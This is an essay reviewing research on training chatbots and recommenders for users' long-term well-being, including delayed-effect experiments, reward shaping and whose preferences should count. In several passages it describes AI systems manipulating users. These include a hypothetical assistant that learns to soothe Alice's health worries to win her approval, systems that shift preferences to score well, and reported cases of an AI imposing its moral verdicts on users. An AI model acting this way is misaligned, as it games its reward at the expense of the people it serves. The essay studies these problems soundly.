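People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this learning in its search engine. A long experiment alone wasn't enough, because showing more ads also changes the number of clicks immediately, and small seasonal shifts in that effect could hide the slower change in users.

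Their solution was to compare people who see the same ads today but have seen different ads in the past. They did this in two ways:

1. **A post-period.** One group sees the usual ads and another sees the new arrangement, typically for about three months. Then both groups receive identical treatment. Any remaining difference in how they click must come from what they learned earlier.
2. **A fresh comparison group every day.** While one group stays on the new arrangement, Google draws a new random group daily from users who normally see the usual ads, and shows it the new arrangement for that day only. Comparing the two groups tracks the learning as it happens.

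In an invented example, the long-exposed group clicks on 2.85 ads per 100 searches and the newcomers click on 3. Both groups see the same quantity and quality of ads that day, so the 5% gap measures how much the long-exposed group has learned to ignore ads.

Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, in a direction that depended on the quality of the ads. The team built models that predicted the long-term effect of a new change from measures of ad quality. They kept the models simple because they had very few data points, each of which required a study of several months. The effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. Google used the findings to change its ad auction in 2011 and to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold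 and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

A chatbot company could add a post-period to its experiments. One group of users would have a flattering model for three months and another would have a neutral one, after which everyone would get the same neutral model. The company would then compare how the two groups respond to disagreement or how much of a task they attempt themselves. Because both groups would be using the same model, the immediate appeal of flattery could no longer affect the comparison. This would detect changes in how people use the chatbot, but it might miss other effects, such as a damaged friendship.

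### How HeartSteps counts the later burden of a prompt

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. Its designers knew that a prompt could help now but do harm later, because people who receive too many start to ignore them. In the first trial, 37 inactive adults used the app for 42 days. At each of five moments a day, it sent a suggestion with a probability of 0.3. Suggestions became less effective as the study went on, and frequent recent prompts were associated with a weaker response and fewer steps later.

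*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) presents a learning algorithm designed for the second HeartSteps trial, which lasted 90 days and enrolled people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a prompt, and its reward is the logarithm of the number of steps taken in the next 30 minutes. An algorithm trained on that reward alone would tend to send too many prompts. Full reinforcement learning with a discount factor (γ) close to 1 would account for the prompts' later negative effects, but with only about 450 decisions per person, its estimates would be too noisy to learn from.

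The researchers therefore kept the short-term reward and added an estimate of the later cost. The algorithm tracks a *dosage*,

$$X_{t+1}=0.95\,X_t+\mathbb{1}[\text{a message was sent since the last decision}],$$

in which a message loses half its weight in a little under three days. If every interval contained a message, the dosage would climb towards 20. From this number and a simple model of how dosage affects future steps, the algorithm calculates a cost $\eta(X)$ each night. At each decision it sends a prompt with a probability equal to its current confidence that the immediate benefit exceeds $\eta(X)$.

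For example, suppose the estimated benefit is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. With no later cost, the algorithm calculates an 84% probability that a prompt is worthwhile. If recent prompts have pushed the cost to 0.15, that probability falls to 31%, so the algorithm usually doesn't send one. Setting $\eta$ to zero turns the algorithm back into a bandit.

Using earlier data to estimate later harm is a practical compromise between a one-step and a long horizon, but those data can go out of date. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) reports that the participants, the technology and the messages have all changed across four deployments of HeartSteps.

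Google and the HeartSteps team each knew which delayed effect to look for and could observe it in clicks or steps within weeks. Some effects of chatbots are similar, such as growing dependence or a loss of patience with disagreement. The effects of career advice are different because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might go wrong.

### Three ways to build a training signal

Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single reply will penalise it. They propose three signals that could, from cheapest to most expensive:

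| Signal | What the developer needs | When feedback arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers scored on each turn | Evidence that the markers predict later welfare | Immediately | Misses any harm that the markers don't cover |
| A model that predicts how the conversation will turn out | Past conversations with known outcomes | During the conversation | Training can exploit the model's errors |
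| Comparison of whole conversations by outcome | A later outcome for every conversation compared | After weeks or months | Each comparison is very noisy |

The markers come from psychology. A rater might check whether a reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites them to consider another person's view, or offers comfort without endorsing their account. These markers are surrogates chosen on theoretical grounds, and the surrogacy condition applies to them too. A chatbot could learn to add a question about the other person's feelings to every reply and still tell users what they want to hear.

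Comparing whole conversations avoids this by using the outcome itself, and developers don't have to decide which reply caused it. But suppose one way of handling such conversations raises users' scores on a general welfare scale by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. If a developer compares one user who received the better treatment with one who received the worse, the first will score higher only 51.4% of the time. Detecting that difference reliably takes nearly 10,000 pairs.

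A narrower question would help more than a larger survey. If the developer asks whether the user regrets how they handled this particular relationship, the conversation may account for much more of the answer. If the treatments differ by 0.5 standard deviations, the better one scores higher in 64% of comparisons, and about 100 pairs are enough to detect the difference. However, a narrow question misses harm elsewhere in the person's life.

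### Faster learning with potential-based shaping

A model that predicts outcomes can supply feedback throughout a conversation, while the real outcome still arrives at the end. Anderson and colleagues suggest combining the two through *potential-based shaping*, a method they credit to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. The developer gives every situation $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as the predicted chance of a good outcome, and adds

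$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. The system gains reward when prospects improve and loses it when they worsen.

Take γ = 1 and a final reward of 1 if the user later has no regrets. The predicted chance starts at 0.5. An empty reassurance lowers it to 0.4, and a question about what the user actually wants raises it to 0.7. The conversation then ends, the potential becomes 0 by convention, and the outcome is good:

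| Step | Ordinary reward | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reassurance | 0 | 0.4 − 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Useful question | 0 | 0.7 − 0.4 | +0.3 |
| Outcome arrives | 1 | 0 − 0.7 | +0.3 |

Shaping makes the difference between the two replies visible immediately. Without it, both would share the credit for the good outcome, and it would take many more conversations to learn that the reassurance had hurt.

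The shaping terms add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, here −0.5, because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same cancellation occurs at any γ. Since the starting situation does not depend on the policy, shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount. A poor predictor can therefore slow learning, but it cannot change how the policies rank. A bonus for every improvement, with no matching loss for setbacks, could change the ranking, because a chatbot could earn it repeatedly by upsetting users and then comforting them.

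For the same reason, shaping does not help in choosing what the system should aim for. If the final reward counts return visits, shaping will help the system learn more quickly how to produce them.

The guarantee also depends on eventually observing the real outcome. If a developer trained only on changes in the prediction to avoid the wait, the total reward would be the final prediction minus the first. The system would then learn to end conversations in states the predictor scores highly, including states it scores too highly.

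### What developers can collect now

Researchers already have many of the instruments they need to measure long-term outcomes. Anderson and colleagues suggest comparing study groups using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a short measure of flourishing. *Long-term Measurements* adds scales for loneliness, confidence in one's own abilities, mental effort and values, and newer ones for compulsive chatbot use and emotional attachment to chatbots.

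The same paper compares three sources of data over time. Randomised trials can identify causes, but participants drop out and may behave differently because they know researchers are reading their conversations. Records of ordinary use show natural behaviour at scale, but they cannot separate the chatbot's effect from everything else, and companies hold most of them. Simulated users let researchers study dangerous situations without exposing anyone, but they become unrealistic over long periods and cannot reveal a harm that is absent from their training data. A developer could use records to notice a possible harm and then a trial to test whether the chatbot causes it.

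Estimating people's scores from their messages would avoid repeated questionnaires. *Long-term Measurements* supports more work on this but describes current estimates as weak and context-specific. A user who never mentions feeling low may still be depressed, and many of the scales reflect Western populations. The timing of messages also matters. Ten mentions of low mood in one evening may be curiosity, while one a week for ten weeks may be a sign of illness.

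Permission also has to last as long as the study. The paper recommends *dynamic consent*, which lets people change what they share as their circumstances change, and *local differential privacy*, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. In a simple version for a yes-or-no question about regret, the device reports the true answer half the time and a coin toss otherwise. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is real, but the company can still estimate the overall rate. The company needs at least four times as many respondents to match the precision it would get without the noise, so strong privacy is much more practical for comparing two models than for scoring individual conversations.

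Anderson and colleagues would use follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated them. A team that trains on predicted welfare should keep some real outcomes out of the training data and check each new model against them, because a predictor that was accurate for the last model may be inaccurate for a model trained to score well on it.

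## Whose judgement of the long run should count

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant must either overrule her current request or break an instruction she gave for exactly this situation.

Carroll and colleagues then make the case harder by supposing that training rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and that it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but feels content and approves of the help she received, though her earlier self, who asked for help, would have been horrified. Measuring her satisfaction more accurately would not settle whether the developer should follow her earlier or later judgement.

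### Eight objectives and three people

An objective for a person who changes has to specify whose reward function scores each step. If $\theta$ stands for a version of the person, the return is

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t),$$

and the designer chooses $\theta$. It can be the person at step $t$, the person at the start, the person at the end, or someone else. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives on a set of small examples, including Bob with his conspiracy theories and Diana with her digital trainer.

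A third example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing to pursue this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he was living as a poet, he would dislike the life.

The table gives the best policy under each objective, assuming Bob starts with his original views, Diana starts tired, and the episode lasts at least three steps.

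| Objective | Whose rewards count | Show Bob conspiracy theories? | Push Derek into poetry? | Nudge Diana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Final | The person at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step | Yes |
| Initial | The person at the start | No | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes | No |
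| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | No | No | No |
| Myopic | The person now, one step at a time | No | Yes | No |
| Privileged | One version or standard that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the system could bring about | No | No | No |

Many people would probably want the answers no, no and yes, but none of the fixed rules in the table gives all three. Bob's and Diana's cases have identical numbers, so any rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike. A designer can get all three answers only by choosing the privileged self separately for each case, which means making the moral decision themselves every time.

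### What speaks for each judge

The case for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. Bob is the counterexample, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his first objection. A defender could reply that if the numbers are right, converting Bob is best because he gets more of what he wants.

That reply assumes that scores from different versions of Bob are on the same scale and can be added up. Carroll and colleagues point out that the original Bob could prevent his conversion by scoring conspiracy theories at −1,000 instead of −100. The converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

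Final reward is attractive because people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But it ignores the objections of every earlier self, so it doesn't penalize changing someone. It therefore rewards influencing Bob even in a single step. More strangely, the best policy for Derek pushes him to write at every step except the last, presumably so that the Derek who gives the verdict again admires poets.

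A system can have reason to alter preferences that its reward ignores, so a designer who chooses the initial self to prevent this may not succeed. Derek's initial self wants him to be a poet, so the system pushes him into that life and keeps him there, although the Derek who lives it scores every step at −10. Choosing the initial self also protects Bob only if the system meets him early enough. If he already believes in conspiracies when the developer records his preferences, the best policy keeps him believing and pulls him back if he recovers. Recording his preferences again later may not help, because he would ask for more of the same.

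The natural shifts objective allows for people changing their minds by themselves. Left alone, though, Derek never starts writing but keeps the ambition, so at every point he would still favour the push. The objective also rules out improving on what would have happened anyway, which is what tutors and therapists are for. The constrained version forbids the system from changing how a person develops at all. This protects both Bob and Derek, but it leaves the system with nothing to do in most of the examples.

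The last candidate is a standard outside the person's actual history. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and some philosophers have proposed an ideal observer who is fully informed, calm and impartial. Such a judge would not fall for a conspiracy theory. But nobody can put Alice in that state and ask her, so somebody else has to say what she would want. Treating one standard as the correct one can also be self-defeating. If the designer picks the ambitious Derek as the true one, serving him produces a Derek who disagrees with that ambitious self.

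### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues also propose a test that avoids choosing among the selves. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person that the system could bring about likes it at least as much as having no system:

$$EU_{\theta}(\pi)\;\ge\;EU_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{inaction}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta .$$

$EU_\theta$ is the expected return as version $\theta$ scores it. The designer picks a Pareto-optimal policy from those that pass. This means that any other passing policy that is better for some versions is worse for others.

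Suppose Bob's example runs for ten steps. The original Bob scores inaction at 100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories $k$ times, he scores the result at 100 − 110$k$, so even one showing fails the test. The converted Bob scores inaction at −1,000 and would welcome any showing, but he can't demand one because the test only allows him to veto changes that leave him worse off than inaction. For the same reason, the trainer can't nudge Diana, because the tired Diana objects.

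Inaction always passes the test, and it may be the only policy that passes when a person's selves at different times disagree sharply. An open-ended assistant would meet thousands of such disagreements, so the test would often rule out every action. Carroll and colleagues accept this and suggest that when no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

Another of their examples shows that the test can also be too lenient. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. The system passes the test because every version of Charlie, calm or anxious, prefers two units to one. But the worry lowers Charlie's own score for his days from −1 to −5. The anxious Charlie counts the worry whether he drinks one unit or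 two, so it cancels out when he compares the two, and no version of him scores the act of making him anxious.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly express a view about moving from one set of preferences to another. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from such views, which they call *meta-preferences*. They argue that influence is unavoidable, so a test that keeps defaulting to inaction has little practical use. Their system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that keep certain costs below fixed limits.

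One of those costs is inner conflict. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, lasting commitments and abstract values, and measure how far these layers recommend different actions. With $D_t$ as the disagreement at step $t$, a policy is admissible only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}D_t\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

A job that pays for a family but leaves no time for them would raise $D_t$. Another limit applies to the person's regret, as they judge it at the end, and others are meant to guard against manipulation and false beliefs.

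This would let the trainer nudge Diana if exercise is among her lasting commitments, which is an improvement on the veto. But the regret limit counts only the final self's regrets, and the converted Bob has none. He may also have little inner conflict, since a convinced believer can be very consistent. Preventing a conversion like his therefore depends mostly on the protection against manipulation, which requires somebody to define manipulation and set $\varepsilon$. Kanwal and Tran sketch the framework and do not test it on people.

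### When the advice has changed the judge

Hindsight feedback relies on the judgement of the person as they are at the end, after the advice may have changed them. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF close to this "final reward" approach too, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Waiting longer reveals more of the consequences but also gives the advice more time to change the person.

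The hindsight experiments on shopping by Liang and colleagues avoided this difficulty because the customer's requirement, such as 8K resolution, was fixed and nothing the chatbot wrote could change it. Career advice, by contrast, can change what a person wants. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone that income matters more than friendship, and they take a better-paid job in a city where they know nobody. A year later they may rate the advice highly because they judge it by the standard the chatbot gave them. An accurate simulation of that year would produce the same high rating if it also simulated the change in values.

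Conversations like this already occur. Sharma and colleagues describe exchanges of about ten to more than 200 messages in which the AI acted as a moral judge of users' spending, dating, drug use and careers. It told them what they "should" and "must" do without asking what they thought worthwhile. Users sought its permission, accepted its verdicts and often adopted its language and rules. In a follow-up survey, these users would be grading the AI by its own standards. Denton and colleagues cite related research in which long use eroded people's trust in their own judgement or drew them towards an AI's beliefs.

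Acting on advice can also change a person's preferences without any persuasion. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people who chose between options then valued the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This effect is most common when the original preference was weak or uncertain, which is also when people tend to ask for advice. So some of a person's later approval of a decision would appear whichever option the chatbot had steered them toward.

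A developer could record what the person wants before giving advice and ask again afterwards. If the earlier and later selves both approve of the advice, the rating is fairly safe to use. If they disagree, the advice may have manipulated the person, or the person may have learned something, and a reviewer would have to read the conversation to tell which. Treating every disagreement as a failure would again lock in what the person wanted at the start.

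Some disagreement is only noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices in sessions spread over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same choice about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors over time, while others varied at random.

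No AI was advising them, so these figures show how much people can waver without one. If 15% of unadvised users reversed a view within two weeks and 25% of advised users did, only the 10-point difference could be due to the advice. The kidney choices concerned strangers, and people may be steadier about their own lives, so a developer would have to measure the background rate separately for each kind of question. Keswani and colleagues also stress that a record of choices does not reveal why somebody changed their answer. Someone may give the same new answer because they reflected or because they were tired, and only reflection gives a developer reason to update the model.

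### Two sets of preferences at once

Alice's two requests came at different times, but people can also want incompatible things at the same moment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an app to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away, though they would have welcomed a refill if it had held salad.

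Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. The user views items one at a time, and three numbers describe the content:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to the considered self, for as long as that self is interested.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that the considered self remains interested.
- $p$ is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

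Each item also uses time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. A session has two phases. The considered self is interested for an average of $1/(1-q)$ items and gains $v-W$ from each. After that the impulsive self keeps the session going for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ and brings the considered self nothing. The average session length $T$ and net value $U$ are therefore

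$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad U=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $U$ would be negative, the considered self does not open the app at all. With $v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net value to the considered self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
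| Higher | 0 | 0, because the user has quit |

An app that adjusts $p$ to maximise session length settles at five-sixths, where the user gains nothing from using it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the user gains nothing whenever moreishness is the only thing such an app can vary. The company in their model wants only to make users happy, but it fails because it assumes that people do what they want.

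Some moreishness can be good for the user if the more moreish items are also more enjoyable. If $v$ is 2 + 0.8$p$ instead of 2, the considered self does best at $p=0.5$, with a net value of 6, so a company that removed everything compelling would make this user worse off.

A company cannot tell from session length alone which of these situations it is in, but other evidence can help. It can survey users about how long they meant to stay. The content is probably moreish if sessions lengthen while fewer people open the app, if many users leave as soon as a suggested break interrupts them, or if more users install tools to limit their own use while the company is increasing engagement.

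These methods estimate what the considered self wants, but they don't establish that this self should prevail. Kleinberg and colleagues assume it should when they treat its preferences as the person's actual ones. That assumption is reasonable for someone who scrolls until three in the morning and regrets it. It is less convincing for a student who plans to study every evening and keeps breaking off to see friends, because the plan may have been a bad one. Their model also holds preferences fixed, so it can represent a user who overindulges but not one who becomes a different person, as Bob does.

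### Honouring impatience or helping people resist it

Some impatience is a settled preference. A person may reasonably want a quick answer now instead of a better one tomorrow, and a system that withheld the quick answer would be meddling. The case for intervening is stronger for someone like Alice, whose preference reversed when the temptation got close (as happens under hyperbolic discounting) and who had asked for help beforehand.

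Designers of self-control tools have long struggled with how strict to make them. Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) note in *SwitchTube* that people click past weak limits, such as a screen-time warning with an "ignore" button, but often abandon a tool in frustration if its blocks have no override. They also cite a study in which people chose demanding restrictions at first and gradually moved to easier ones.

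A survey of 606 American YouTube users found that about half were trying to change how they used the site or planned to within a month. Only about a third of their goals were to watch less. About half were to watch different things, such as fewer comedy videos and more educational ones, and a time limit doesn't help people meet those goals.

Lukoff and colleagues then built an app with two ways into YouTube, one that opened on recommendations and one that opened on a search box. Over three weeks, 46 people who wanted to change their habits spent a week with each of these and a week with a version that let them switch between the two at any time. The switchable version generally gave people a greater sense of control, more satisfaction and a better match with their goals, even though the tempting version was always one tap away.

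The trial was small and each version lasted only a week, so people might have drifted towards the tempting mode later. It is still useful evidence that a commitment can help even when people can undo it. Participants could also see which mode they were in and change it themselves, which they could not do with a recommender that privately infers what their better self wants.

For Alice, this suggests an assistant that reminds her of her earlier request and her reason for it, offers something she would have approved of, and orders the fast food if she still wants it. She could also agree in advance to a waiting period before any change to the rule takes effect. The wait would usually screen out a late-night craving without blocking a considered change of mind. Alice would set the length of the delay herself, so the assistant would enforce her own rule about which of her later requests to trust.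 But the delay would not reveal whether weeks of soothing conversation had caused her to change her mind.

### An opt-in mode for well-being

Anderson and colleagues would build this kind of choice into chatbots. They propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term well-being, while people who want code or a summary keep the ordinary one. Within the new mode the user picks a role for the assistant:

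- **Concierge.** The assistant does what the user asks.
- **Collaborator.** It thinks the problem through with the user.
- **Coach.** It challenges the user when that matters.

If a user's study plan skips half the syllabus, an assistant acting as a concierge might tidy the timetable, a collaborator might ask what the exam covers, and a coach would point out the gap. When the assistant disagrees with the user, it has to give a short reason based on the user's stated goals or on evidence. The user can overrule the assistant, change the goal or change the assistant's role.

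The assistant would also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It would first slow down and name the pattern, and only later suggest outside help. Providers would have to publish what each mode optimises and repeat their evaluations after every major update.

Critics can object that this is still paternalism, because a company decides what is good for people and trains a persuasive system to promote it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI may resist a user's wishes for the sake of the user's flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define it. Anderson and colleagues say the concern is real and respond to it with choice, reversibility and openness about the objective.

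That is a good answer to open disagreement. A user who has asked for a coach, hears why it objects and can dismiss the objection loses very little freedom. Training on immediate approval, the present default, also shapes what people come to believe and do, and users did not choose it.

A right to override the assistant protects users less when they cannot see its influence. It guards only against advice they would want to reject, and someone who has absorbed the assistant's standards will not feel the need to override it. Choosing "coach" also settles the style of the conversation but not the coach's purpose, and users do not set how much weight training gives to avoiding regret against making progress towards goals. The company would have less to decide if users wrote their goals in their own words and were asked from time to time whether those goals still held.

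An override is also less appropriate when someone else could be harmed. Alice may eat what she likes, but helping a user deceive a partner also affects the partner. Anderson and colleagues would therefore add constraints on harm to others that apply whatever role the user chooses.

They concede that making the well-being mode opt-in does not eliminate paternalism, because defaults, labels and menu layout still steer people, and they want providers to audit these choices. This matters because the people who would gain most may never switch the mode on. In the blind comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, slightly more than half of participants wanted to continue with the flattering chatbot. Making the well-being mode the default would reach those people, but they would not have asked for it.

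An audit could measure how much the default setting influences which mode people use. A company could start half its new users in the ordinary mode and half in the well-being mode, describe both in the same neutral words, and make switching equally easy. If the two groups ended up with similar shares in each mode, users would be making the choice themselves. If 85% of each group stayed where they started, the company would be choosing for most of them, and it would have to justify its default with evidence of how each mode affects people.
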